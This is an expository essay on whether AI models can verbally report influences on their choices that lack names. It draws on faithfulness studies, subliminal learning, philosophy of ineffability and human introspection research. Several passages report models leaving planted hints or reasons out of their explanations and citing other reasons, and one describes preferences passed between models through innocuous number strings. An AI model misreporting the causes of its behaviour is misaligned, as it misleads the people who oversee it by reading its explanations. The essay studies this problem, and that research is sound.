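# Can AI models report influences on their behaviour that have no natural description in words?

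## What is an influence with no natural description?

Companies build chatbots and software agents that answer questions, compare products and operate websites on large language models, which learn to predict text. When a user asks such a model why it recommended one hotel over another, it may generate an explanation that mentions the price and the reviews. But the causes of its choice need not be words. Many current models take images as well as text, so the choice can depend on the light in a photograph or the layout of the booking page. It can also depend on a pattern in the numbers that the model computes internally, for which nobody has a word.

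Whether a model can report influences that have no natural description is partly a question about language and partly one about how these models work. The question matters in practice because people do much of the work of overseeing AI systems by reading what the systems write. Researchers have used similar names for several different things they measured, so this section first defines the terms.

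### Influence as a difference between runs

An influence is a feature of the input or of the model's internal state that, if changed, would change the output, other things being equal. Suppose a model acting as a shopping assistant chooses between two products shown side by side, and the picture of the left-hand one has a thin grey border. The model picks the left-hand product in 70 of 100 trials. When an experimenter removes the border and changes nothing else, the model picks that product in 50 of another 100 trials. The border has an effect of 20 percentage points, even if the model never mentions it and cites the product's battery life in all 200 explanations.

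With 100 trials with the border and 100 without, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 20-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though a 5-point one could easily be. If removing the border also shifts the picture by a few pixels, the experimenter has measured the combined effect of the border and the shift. The totals also don't show which choices the border changed. If it never pushes a choice to the right, it accounts for 20 of the 70 left-hand picks, and the other 50 would have been the same without it. A truthful account of any single pick could therefore claim at most that the border raised the odds.

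Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) formalise the idea in *Walk the Talk?*. They change one concept in a question, hold the rest fixed, and measure how far the model's distribution of answers moves, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, equal to zero when they are identical). They then average over the values the concept could have taken. For the border, which has only one alternative, the effect is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.09.

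Their opening example shows why the measurement cannot rely on the model's own explanations. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it preferred candidate B, a woman, 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred B 30% of the time. The model's explanations mentioned skills, personality and age, but never gender.

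This procedure can show that a feature influenced a model even if the experimenter has no words for the feature. The experimenter only needs to be able to change it, for instance by editing pixels or altering the model's internal numbers.

### From pixels to words

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. The usual design has three parts, which the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) calls a vision encoder, a "merger" and a large language model.

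The system first cuts the image into small squares. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a range of VLMs on images of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into 256 squares of 14 by 14. The encoder turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the rest of the picture. A projection layer then converts these vectors to the length of the vectors that the language model uses for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (In Qwen3-VL the merger does this, and also packs each two-by-two block of vectors into one.) From this point the image and text vectors pass through the same layers. After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

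Only that last step produces words. A grey border slightly changes many numbers, which can raise the probability of the token "left" without the phrase "grey border" occurring at any step. Training does not require the phrase to occur either. Brown and colleagues applied the training loss, the error signal that adjusts a model, only to text tokens, so the vectors for pieces of an image never had to match words. Some newer models have no encoder and take in the squares almost unprocessed, but the image still arrives as vectors.

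These vectors have some connection to language. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of image vectors inside language models, shows that a researcher can readily match them to words in context, at every layer and even at the input. But the researcher, not the model, does the matching, using a special tool, and a word close to an image vector conveys far less than a statement that the border affected the choice.

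### Reasoning text, later explanations and direct questions

A verbal report is anything a model says about what drove its behaviour. The same model may report an influence at one moment but not at another.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text, called the chain of thought, can affect the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted sentences in the chain of thought. For example, when a model was asked to list the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, they added a resolution to leave out Einstein. Across 50 such questions and three models, the expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists without the planted sentence and in 7% to 44% with it, depending on the model and the wording.

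A later explanation is a model's answer to an open "why?" about something it has already done. When Hao and colleagues asked the same models why Einstein was missing, the replies mostly gave some other reason. The models disclosed the planted reason in 1% to 18% of replies when it was outrageous (hatred of humans) and in 14% to 71% when it was mild. The true reason was already a sentence in the model's own reasoning, so a lack of words cannot explain why the replies left it out. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found a comparable gap in 12 openly available models that had received hints towards particular answers. A keyword search found acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts and 28.6% of answer texts.

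When asking a direct question, such as "Did the border affect your choice?", the questioner supplies the possible cause. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, compare one such case with a more open-ended explanation. Asked to describe how it had written a poem about elephants, Google's Gemini said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They also asked Gemini whether its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, was high or low. In a low-temperature run it answered correctly, based on the style of its recent responses. They count a self-report as introspective only if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. The poem explanation fails that test. The temperature answer passes, but it is a thin sort of introspection, since anyone reading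 the same responses could have made the same guess.

Direct questions are also limited when the influence has no name, because the questioner needs a phrase for it or at least some other way to refer to it.

### Mentioning a cue and crediting it

A cue is a feature that experimenters add or vary to see whether it changes the model's answer. The shopping assistant acknowledges the cue if it writes "the left-hand picture has a grey border", and also attributes its choice to the cue if it writes "the border drew me to the left-hand product". "The border makes no difference" is an acknowledgment without an attribution, and in the example above it is false. An attribution can also be false, if the border had no effect. A faithful report names the influences that actually affected the behaviour, and checking whether a report is faithful requires comparing runs.

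Papers differ in how they classify a model's mention of a cue. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) counts any explicit reference to the cue as acknowledgment, even if the model rejects the cue, and leaves faithfulness to be judged on further evidence. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) sorts reasoning texts by whether the model relied on the cue, mentioned it but set it aside, or left it out, and counts only reliance as faithful.

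A rate of "faithfulness" means little unless one knows whether the researchers counted mentions of a hint or signs that it had served as a reason. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) used three methods to score 10,276 reasoning texts in which a hint had changed the model's answer. A search for set phrases found the hint in 74.4% of the texts, and the same search backed by a panel of language models found it in 82.6%. A single, stricter model, which looked for signs that the hint had served as a reason, found them in 69.7%. Where the hint was someone's stated opinion, the panel method gave 97.3% and the stricter model 53.9%. Most of these texts mentioned the opinion, but in nearly half of them the stricter model found no sign that it had served as a reason.

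*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a reasoning text that omits a hint may be incomplete without being untrue, because any short narrative leaves out much of what a large network computes. Zaman and Srivastava sampled many reasoning texts per question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries. When the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the answer, extra tries hardly raised the chance of a mention, and all 16 still tended to omit it. So incompleteness may explain some omissions, but it seems a poor explanation for the omission of the black squares.

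### Three grades of difficulty

Some influences are easier to put into words than others. The easiest cases are features that have a short, ordinary name but that models still seldom mention. Balasubramanian and colleagues asked vision-language models which of two objects, each outlined by a coloured box, was nearer the camera. They found that thickening one box could shift the answers, yet the models' reasoning almost never mentioned the thickness, even though a phrase like "the red box is thicker" would have described it.

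Features in the middle grade are ones that a speaker can convey only at length or by pointing, such as a texture, an exact shade or the overall composition of a photograph. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a similar division when they sorted points on photographed objects into those with a familiar name, such as a bicycle's pedal, and those without, such as the junction between the handlebars and the stem. A model had to find the matching point in a second photograph, from four options. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, reasoning in text first, was right on 65.3% of named points and 47.9% of unnamed ones. When the researchers skipped the text and compared the model's internal vectors directly, the figures were 68.6% and 61.6%, so the vectors held much of the information missing from the text-based answers. The test measures matching, and a model might be able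 to report an influence that it cannot match, or match one that it cannot report. But the results do show that the lack of a name can make a point harder for a model to match when it has to work through words.

This grade has no sharp boundary, because "the junction between the handlebars and the stem" is itself a description. Shahgir and colleagues also used random squiggles, whose only exact description is a list of coordinates, and no reader would picture the shape from that list.

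The hardest grade covers features with no known description. One example is a direction in activation space. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A few thousand of them can serve as coordinates, so that each internal state is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers can shift the state in any direction and check whether the output changes. A direction picked at random may not match anything people have a word for.

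Another example is a statistical regularity in strings of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a regularity can carry a preference from one model to another. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything besides numbers and separators, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes says "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. The effect is fragile. In these experiments, it vanished when the researchers retrained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, and it usually faded when the instructions at test time differed from those in training. But where it occurs, something in the numbers has changed the student's behaviour, even though a person reading them would see nothing about cats.

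An influence with no known description today may be given one later. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction that would best predict such number strings. Their method produced a text naming the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs, and a closely related earlier method did so in 17. Seven methods of other kinds never did. The successful runs recovered the instruction behind the numbers, but the regularity among the digits that carries it still has no description. Whether some features can never be described in words is a separate, older dispute.

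Most experiments on what models report stay within the easiest grade, partly because of how researchers build them. Balasubramanian and colleagues had a language model judge each reasoning text, using a prompt with a blank for the cue's name. Matton and colleagues had a language model list the concepts in each question before testing those concepts. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, edit only the parts of an image that the model's explanation has already cited. None of these tests can include an influence that has no phrase to describe it. If a model doesn't mention a thick red box, which it has the words to describe, there is little reason to expect it to do better with a texture. But the two omissions could have different causes, and a model that learned to mention every box might be no better at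 describing the texture.

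## Is anything beyond words, or only not yet named?

Levinson and Majid (2014) define ineffability as the "difficulty or impossibility of putting certain experiences into words". The difference between difficulty and impossibility matters a lot for AI models, because a larger vocabulary or a longer explanation could let a model report an influence that is merely difficult to describe, but no amount of training will help if description is impossible. The philosopher John Searle held that whatever people can think, they can also say. Others think that perception contains more than any vocabulary could describe, and their arguments mostly concern colours and sounds.

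### Two similar blues

A person who sees two very similar blue paint chips side by side can tell at once that they differ, but is no longer sure when the chips are shown one after the other. The philosopher Diana Raffman built an argument on this finding in 1995, and Mandik (2011) sets it out step by step in *Color-consciousness conceptualism* in order to attack it. Its premises are that the two blues produce different experiences, and that a person has a concept of the first blue only if they can remember it a moment later. Since the person fails to tell the second blue from the first, they have not remembered the first, and so they experienced a shade without having a concept of it. If this is right, the person can hardly have a word for the shade either, at least not one they could apply correctly twice.

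The same gap exists in hearing. According to *Just noticeable differences*, people with absolute pitch, who can name a note without a reference note, can identify perhaps 100 pitches but tell many thousands apart. For colour, Mandik says people can distinguish about ten million shades, while English has eleven basic colour terms.

Mandik doubts the first step of Raffman's argument. Perhaps the two blues don't look different when a person sees them separately, and each just looks light blue. When they are side by side, the person can also apply a comparison ("darker than"), and the two look different. This is less odd than it sounds, because the same chip can seem grey in some surroundings and bright yellow in others. Mandik treats the reply as a first approximation and admits that it has real weaknesses when an experiment controls for surroundings.

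The two sides disagree about what the person experienced but agree about what the person can do. Someone who picked the second chip can truthfully say "I took the darker one" when both chips are in view, but may have nothing useful to say when only one is. An influence is also a difference between two cases, so it is often best reported as a comparison. But a model usually sees only one of the two cases. For example, a shopping assistant looking at a warmly lit photograph of a hotel has no coolly lit version to compare it with.

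Raffman's argument also depends on limits of human memory that models don't share. A vision-language model can use the vectors for an image as long as the image stays in its input, so it need not lose an exact shade within a second or two of seeing it. It is more likely to lose the shade when it has to turn the vectors into words.

### How much a phrase can carry

*Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (Ji, Elmoznino et al., 2023) treats ineffability as lost information. It measures the richness of a state X by its entropy, H(X), the average number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to specify the state. The state's ineffability is H(X|Y), the average number of bits still missing after someone has heard the report Y. This equals H(X) minus the information shared by the state and the report.

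In their model, a person loses information at two points. Working memory can start in any of a very large number of patterns of brain activity, but it settles into one of a smaller number of stable patterns, called attractors. Only the stable pattern is available for speech. Putting it into words loses more information, as when someone says they "saw a fat cat" and leaves out its colour, its pose and the room it was in. Later steps can't restore what earlier ones lost. A person might see a difference between two similar blues while both are in view, but their memory of each might then settle into the same light blue, which would fit Raffman's finding.

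If all ten million shades of colour are equally likely, specifying one takes about 23.3 bits. One of eleven colour terms supplies at most 3.5 bits, so nearly 20 are lost, and the average term covers about 900,000 shades.

For a neural network the gap is far larger. Ji and colleagues allow 8 bits per character of text, so a phrase of 20 characters carries at most 160 bits and can distinguish at most 2^160 states, or about 10^48. An activation vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, so it can take 2^65,536 values, a number with more than 19,000 digits. Each 20-character string would therefore have to cover about 2^65,376 vectors on average. Both counts are upper limits, since real activations cluster and most strings of characters mean nothing, but no realistic correction would close the gap.

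Anyone could still write the vector out in full in 8,192 characters, a few pages of gibberish, so it is not unsayable. As Ji and colleagues point out, a picture worth a thousand words is not ineffable for that reason alone, because one can say a thousand words.

More importantly, reporting an influence does not require describing the model's whole state. If a grey border made a choice more likely, the words "grey border" are enough to report it, however many other numbers the vector contains. The calculation rules out a complete account of the model's state but leaves open whether the model can name the feature that influenced its choice.

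Counting sets of shades gives a more worrying result. Suppose a network responds to some particular set of the ten million shades and ignores the rest. There are 2^10,000,000 such sets, and phrases of 20 characters can pick out at most 2^160 of them. Almost every possible feature of this kind therefore has no short description, even in a domain as simple as colour. Ji and colleagues also use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. For almost all of these sets, that program would be about as long as a list of the shades. But training does not choose features at random, and many of the features that networks learn, such as edges, faces and lighting, have short names. Only empirical work can show how many of the others affect what models do.

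### Pointing, describing and coining a word

Someone who lacks a word for a shade can still hold up a paint chip and say "that shade". The philosopher John McDowell argued in the 1990s that this is enough to have a concept of the shade, and philosophers call such concepts demonstrative. If he is right, people can have a concept of any colour they see, because they can point to it.

Mandik describes two objections. In the first, a customer in a paint shop picks a chip, says "let's paint the flat this colour", and drops the chip into a pile of similar ones. The customer may then have no idea which chip it was. If having a concept means being able to recognise the same thing again, "this colour" did not express one. The philosopher Philippe Chuard replies that someone who has just lost all memory of their past could still recognise a triangle as a triangle, although they could not say whether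 they had seen that shape before. In the second objection, a fog lifts while someone looks at a painted wall. The wall's colour looks different from one minute to the next, but "that shade" refers to the same shade throughout, so the phrase can pick out the paint's colour without capturing how it looked.

Pointing to a sample works well enough as a way to report a cause if both parties can see it and the speaker can indicate which aspect of it matters. Pointing at a photograph alone does not show whether the light or the composition made the difference. Pointing also fails if the monitor reads only text.

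Mandik prefers longer descriptions. A person who doesn't know the word "vermilion" can call the shade more red than orange, or more orange than blood-red, and can combine such phrases without limit. A hundred colour words give 100 million sequences of four, more than enough for ten million shades. It is harder to get speaker and listener to agree on which shade each sequence refers to.

A coined word has the same problem. A new word for a shade would be useless to the customer who dropped the chip unless the word were tied to a standard. Some communities have solved the problem this way. Web designers, for example, specify one of about 16.8 million colours with a six-character code, such as 2F6DB3. Hardly anyone can picture the colour from the code, but any screen can display it. Researchers have also tried teaching coined words to models.

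### When the indescribable was only undescribed

Commercial hatcheries need to separate male from female chicks within hours of hatching, when the birds look almost identical. Professional sexers do it by glancing at a pinhead-sized bump inside the chick's vent. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), they handle about 1,000 birds an hour with more than 98% accuracy and often claim to have no idea how they decide. Their skill looks like a clear example of knowledge that nobody can put into words.

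In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), the psychologists Biederman and Shiffrar put much of the chick sexers' skill into words. Biederman had studied a published set of 18 pictures on and off for almost twenty years without seeing how the sexes differed. The researchers asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the critical area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

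They put this on one sheet of instructions that took about a minute to read. It told people where to look and said that males look round "like a ball or watermelon", while females look flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Novices classified 60.5% of the pictures correctly before reading it and 84% afterwards. Novices who saw the pictures twice without the sheet got slightly worse. Five professionals scored 72%.

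The pictures came from a collection of rare and difficult types, and sexers normally handle live birds, whose bumps they can squeeze to see the shape better. The professionals' low score therefore does not show that a minute of reading beats years of practice, and Biederman and Shiffrar doubted that their novices could match professionals in a hatchery. The pattern of errors is more informative. The novices' scores on individual pictures had a correlation of 0.21 with the professionals' scores before the instructions and 0.82 afterwards. If the professionals had been using something quite different from the shape of the bump, there would be little reason for both groups to find the same pictures difficult.

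Some of the sexers already had some words for this supposedly wordless knowledge, describing males as "round" and females as "pointy". But the sheet also used sketches, and part of the skill remained undescribed. Sexers needed about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy but around three years to reach their best, and they spent much of the extra time learning very rare types. Still, Carlson, who had the skill, only had to point, and outsiders found the phrase by comparing the pictures. People's failures to explain their own choices are therefore weak evidence that no explanation in words exists.

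Sometimes a whole language lacks the words for something. English speakers find smells much harder to name than colours, but this is not true of speakers of every language. Asifa Majid and Niclas Burenhult (2014) tested speakers of Jahai, the language of a group of hunter-gatherers on the Malay Peninsula. In *Language models and the ineffable*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott cites their finding that smells in such communities are as "codable" as things people see, meaning that speakers agree on the word for a smell about as reliably as on the word for something they see. A model trained mainly on English text would probably inherit English's gap in smell vocabulary.

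Trott's essay also discusses pain, for which English has more words than people tend to notice. The McGill Pain Questionnaire asks patients to choose from lists of adjectives. "Throbbing" is not very informative on its own, but listing it with "pulsing", "beating" and "flickering" makes clear that it describes rhythm. The patient's answers do not convey what the pain is like, but they can give a doctor some information about its cause. A similarly partial description may often be enough for overseeing a model.

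### Race in X-rays

Chick sexing was an easy case in one respect, because it depended mostly on a single feature. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found a much harder case in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans, a task that radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. The study shows how difficult it can be for anyone to describe what a network has picked up, but it can't show what a model would report, because these networks do not produce text.

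Gichoya and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen member of a group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation of the groups gives 1. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99. They then checked how well simpler models could predict race using only the factors that would most obviously explain this result.

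| Possible explanation | AUC from this alone | AUC from the images |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Diagnosed diseases | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Breast density and age (mammograms) | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build combined | 0.65 | above 0.95 |

Removing the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows up, left the AUC at about 0.95, although some bone may have remained visible. A network trained on data with diseases balanced across the groups did worse, at 0.75, but still far better than chance.

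The signal had no clear location either. The networks usually performed almost as well on one ninth of the image as on the whole. When the researchers filtered out everything except very fine detail, the networks still performed well on images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate any specific image feature responsible for the signal.

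Later studies have explained part of this. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether the information lies in the grey levels of the pixels rather than in the anatomy. They found that a network can predict race from a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey, with no information about shapes. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) points to how hospitals take the images, including the position from which they X-ray the patient. The result may also depend on the type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that predictions of race from ultrasound videos of the heart were less accurate, did not carry over well between institutions, and seemed to depend on known differences between the groups.

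*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for words. The system describes small samples from two sets of X-rays, proposes differences in plain language and checks each proposal against the full sets. As in the earlier work, comparing racial groups pointed to how the images were taken rather than to anatomy. But the system is not very reliable. In a test with known differences, its top answer was right for 47% of the pairs of sets, and for 23% of the hardest pairs. It also searches only among phrases, so it would always return one, even if no phrase described the real difference.

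None of this amounts to a full description. "The distribution of grey levels" identifies where some of the information is, but not which distribution goes with which group, or why. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, review these findings and still call the signal diffuse. They also used AUC to measure how much information about race was in the internal vectors of networks trained to diagnose disease. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the AUC from 0.623 to 0.593 on data from another hospital, but made no difference on data from the original hospital.

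They also warn that a network may be able to detect race without using it in a diagnosis, in which case there would be no influence to report. Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so whatever signal those networks found did influence their output.

The evidence so far most plausibly means that the networks combine many weak signals, some of which people can now name. A complete description might exist but be too long for anyone to use. Someone reading a model's explanations could then be in much the same position as if the signals could not be put into words at all.

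### Testing for something that has no name

Trott argues that nobody could test whether a text-only language model grasps a truly ineffable concept. Such a model takes in text and returns text or probabilities of text, so a researcher would have to write the concept into the questions, which is impossible for an ineffable one. If a concept can be written down, a model could in principle learn the right answers from other text, without whatever experience gives people the concept. It could even rely on an enormous lookup table of questions and answers.

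This argument seems right about question-and-answer tests, and Trott explicitly limits it to models trained on text alone. But it depends on language being the researcher's only tool, and researchers can also edit images directly.

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, did this with medical images. They trained a network to classify the images, then trained an image generator to produce realistic pictures that preserved the features the classifier relied on. They turned each of the generator's internal settings up and down to find the ones that most changed the classifier's output. They measured these effects before anyone had described them in words, then showed the altered pictures to a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists and asked what had changed. In photographs of eyes, one attribute that pushed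 the classifier towards predicting low haemoglobin turned out to be eye make-up. In photographs of the retina, the researchers found previously unknown differences associated with sex.

The same approach could test what a vision-language model reports. An experimenter would alter one such attribute, confirm that the model's answers shift, and ask the model to explain its choice. Since there would be no agreed phrase to compare the explanation with, the experimenter could score it by how well readers who had seen only the explanation sort new images into altered and unaltered ones. Biederman and Shiffrar judged their instruction sheet similarly, by whether novices could sort chicks with it.

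If the readers did no better than chance, the influence might be beyond words, or the model might just have described it badly. The experimenter could then give a second group of readers a description written by people who had compared the altered and unaltered images directly. If those readers succeeded, usable words existed and the model had failed to find them. If they failed too, the influence might be beyond words, or finding the words might take someone who spends more time looking, as Biederman did with the chicks.

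## Can people report what their perception did to their choices?

The chick sexers knew that they were looking for something, but people also respond to things they see or hear without realising that these made any difference. Psychologists have spent half a century studying how people explain their choices. Their results show that a fluent and sincere explanation can miss a cause, and that an experimenter can easily mistake the effects of a bad question for a lack of self-knowledge. The results don't carry over directly to language models, which differ from people in memory and training.

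### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly. The researchers found the effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers through the smell of the clothes.

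In another of their studies, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word-association task. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, eight such cues doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide". Some of these reasons may have been true, since about half of the students who gave the expected answer would presumably have given it without the cue.

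When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. But the students did not seem to know which answers the pairs had affected. For some answers, no students reported an effect, while for another, the number who reported one was 2.44 times the number the pairs had probably influenced.

All these cues had names. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately used mostly verbal cues, so that participants could not fail merely because they lacked the words. Their results show that people can fail to report an influence even when they have a word for it, but provide little direct evidence about influences that have no name. They expected those to be harder to report. People judge one another partly by posture, gaze and tone of voice, and Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people would overlook these cues when explaining their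 judgments, partly because language has few labels for them.

### Explanations from general beliefs about causes

People readily explain their choices, even if they cannot observe what caused them. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that they do this by judging what would be a plausible cause. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may simply have asked themselves why people enjoy parties. A stocking's knit is a plausible reason for preferring it, unlike its place on a table.

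On this theory, people should also credit plausible causes that had no effect. In one test, students watched a documentary while someone ran a power saw in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

An experiment Norman Maier published in 1931 shows both errors. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold both at once. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them said the twirling had helped and denied that the swinging cord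 had played any part.

If explanations come from general beliefs, an outsider with the same beliefs should be able to guess them. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read an application for a counselling job. The experimenters varied five facts about the applicant, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. A second group, the observers, never saw the application and only predicted how each fact would affect such ratings. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

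| Rating of the applicant | Participants' reports and the real effects | Participants' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants were accurate about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where most people share clear beliefs about what ought to matter, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who knows just the general situation. This standard is useful even if their results are weaker than they look.

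One statistical weakness is that each correlation compares only five averages, one for each fact. With five points, a correlation of 0.8 would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the low correlations in the table cannot rule out fairly good self-knowledge. Averaging could also hide accurate self-reports. If one woman cared about the spilled coffee and another did not, and both said so correctly, the study could not show that either was right. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

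### Was position the right thing to ask about?

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), raise a different objection to the stockings study, one that other psychologists first made in 1978. Suppose shoppers look at the pairs one at a time from left to right and prefer each new pair if it seems no worse than the last. Since all four are identical, they will end up with the right-most pair. They compared quality throughout, so they are right to say they chose on quality. Newell and Shanks compare them to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be strange to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

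Nisbett and Wilson suggested that a habit of "shopping around" might explain the effect, but they did not ask shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in sequence. They would have had to ask this to show that the shoppers were unaware of how they chose.

This is a strong objection to using the study as evidence against introspection. But position was still an influence in the sense used here, because a pair's place in the row changed its chances of being chosen. Someone relying on the shoppers' explanations would have wrongly concluded that the right-hand stockings were better. An explanation can honestly describe the last step in a decision and still leave out what an outsider most needs to know.

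The choice was also unusual. The stockings were identical, so shoppers had no good reason to prefer one pair, and any reason they gave would be wrong. In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's article, a philosopher calls the set-up "a virtual invitation to confabulation", meaning that it encourages people to make up an explanation they sincerely believe. On this view, judging introspection from such a case is like judging colour vision in dim light. The dispute continues, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings case misidentify what the shoppers were supposed to introspect on.

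### Liking what one cannot recognise

The shoppers could see where the stockings were, but in experiments on perceptual priming, people often can't remember the earlier stimulus or never noticed it. Someone who has recently read a word is better at completing it from a few of its letters. Patients with amnesia show this effect too, even if they have no memory of reading the word. Endel Tulving and Daniel Schacter reviewed such findings in 1990 and argued that perceptual priming depends on a separate memory system, which deals with the form of things rather than their meaning.

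People can also be primed by something they never consciously see. In a typical experiment with "masked" primes, the researcher flashes an arrow for a few hundredths of a second and immediately covers it with another pattern. People report seeing no arrow, but they respond faster to a second, visible arrow if it points the same way as the hidden one.

Other experiments measured what people like. Nisbett and Wilson describe one in which the psychologist W. R. Wilson played sequences of tones to people who were attending to something else. Afterwards the listeners reported hearing no tones. When they later heard the same sequences mixed with new ones, they could tell old from new no better than chance, but they preferred the old ones. In 1980 William Kunst-Wilson and Robert Zajonc reported a visual version, in which people preferred irregular shapes that they had seen in very brief flashes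 and could not recognise.

These experiments come closer to testing influences that have no names, because most people would struggle to describe an irregular polygon or a short run of tones. But a lack of words was not the main obstacle to reporting the influence. "I've seen this one before" would have been an adequate report of the cause, and participants could not pick out the familiar items even when the question required no description. Their preferences still reflected which items they had encountered before.

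Ease of perception may be part of the explanation. In 1998 Rolf Reber, Piotr Winkielman and Norbert Schwarz found that people liked simple pictures more when the pictures were easier to see, for example because the figure contrasted more with the background. A viewer could easily describe the contrast. But the ease of seeing a picture can feel like a quality of the picture itself, so a viewer would naturally explain liking it by saying that it is pretty.

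### Which priming results held up

Researchers have also used the word "priming" for more ambitious claims, and some of the best known have failed later tests. In a 1996 experiment by John Bargh and colleagues, people read sentences containing words associated with old age and then walked more slowly down a corridor. Newell and Shanks list three later papers that failed to reproduce the effect. They also cite four failed attempts to reproduce a finding that people who recall an unethical act are more likely to take an antiseptic wipe. Another study found that a heavy backpack makes a hill look steeper, but later work suggested that participants had guessed the hypothesis and gone along with it.

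The main dispute about masked primes is whether people really saw nothing. In one study that Newell and Shanks discuss, researchers showed participants either an Israeli flag or a scrambled version for 16 milliseconds before questions about politics. The flag affected their answers and how they later voted. Participants did no better than chance when asked which images were flags, so the researchers concluded that the flags were invisible. But people who are unsure may say "scrambled" even when they caught a glimpse of the flag. They may also stop trying if every image is nearly impossible to see. In another experiment, researchers mixed in easier images to keep people motivated, and participants became better at identifying the difficult ones.

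The evidence for the basic perceptual effects is much stronger. Many laboratories have found that priming survives amnesia and that a matching masked prime speeds up simple responses. Newell and Shanks do not include either effect in their list of failed replications.

They nevertheless conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decision making in the areas they review. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that research has not established an "intelligent" unconscious that makes complex decisions, but argue that this leaves room for simpler unconscious influences. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, accept much of the advice on method but reject the broader scepticism.

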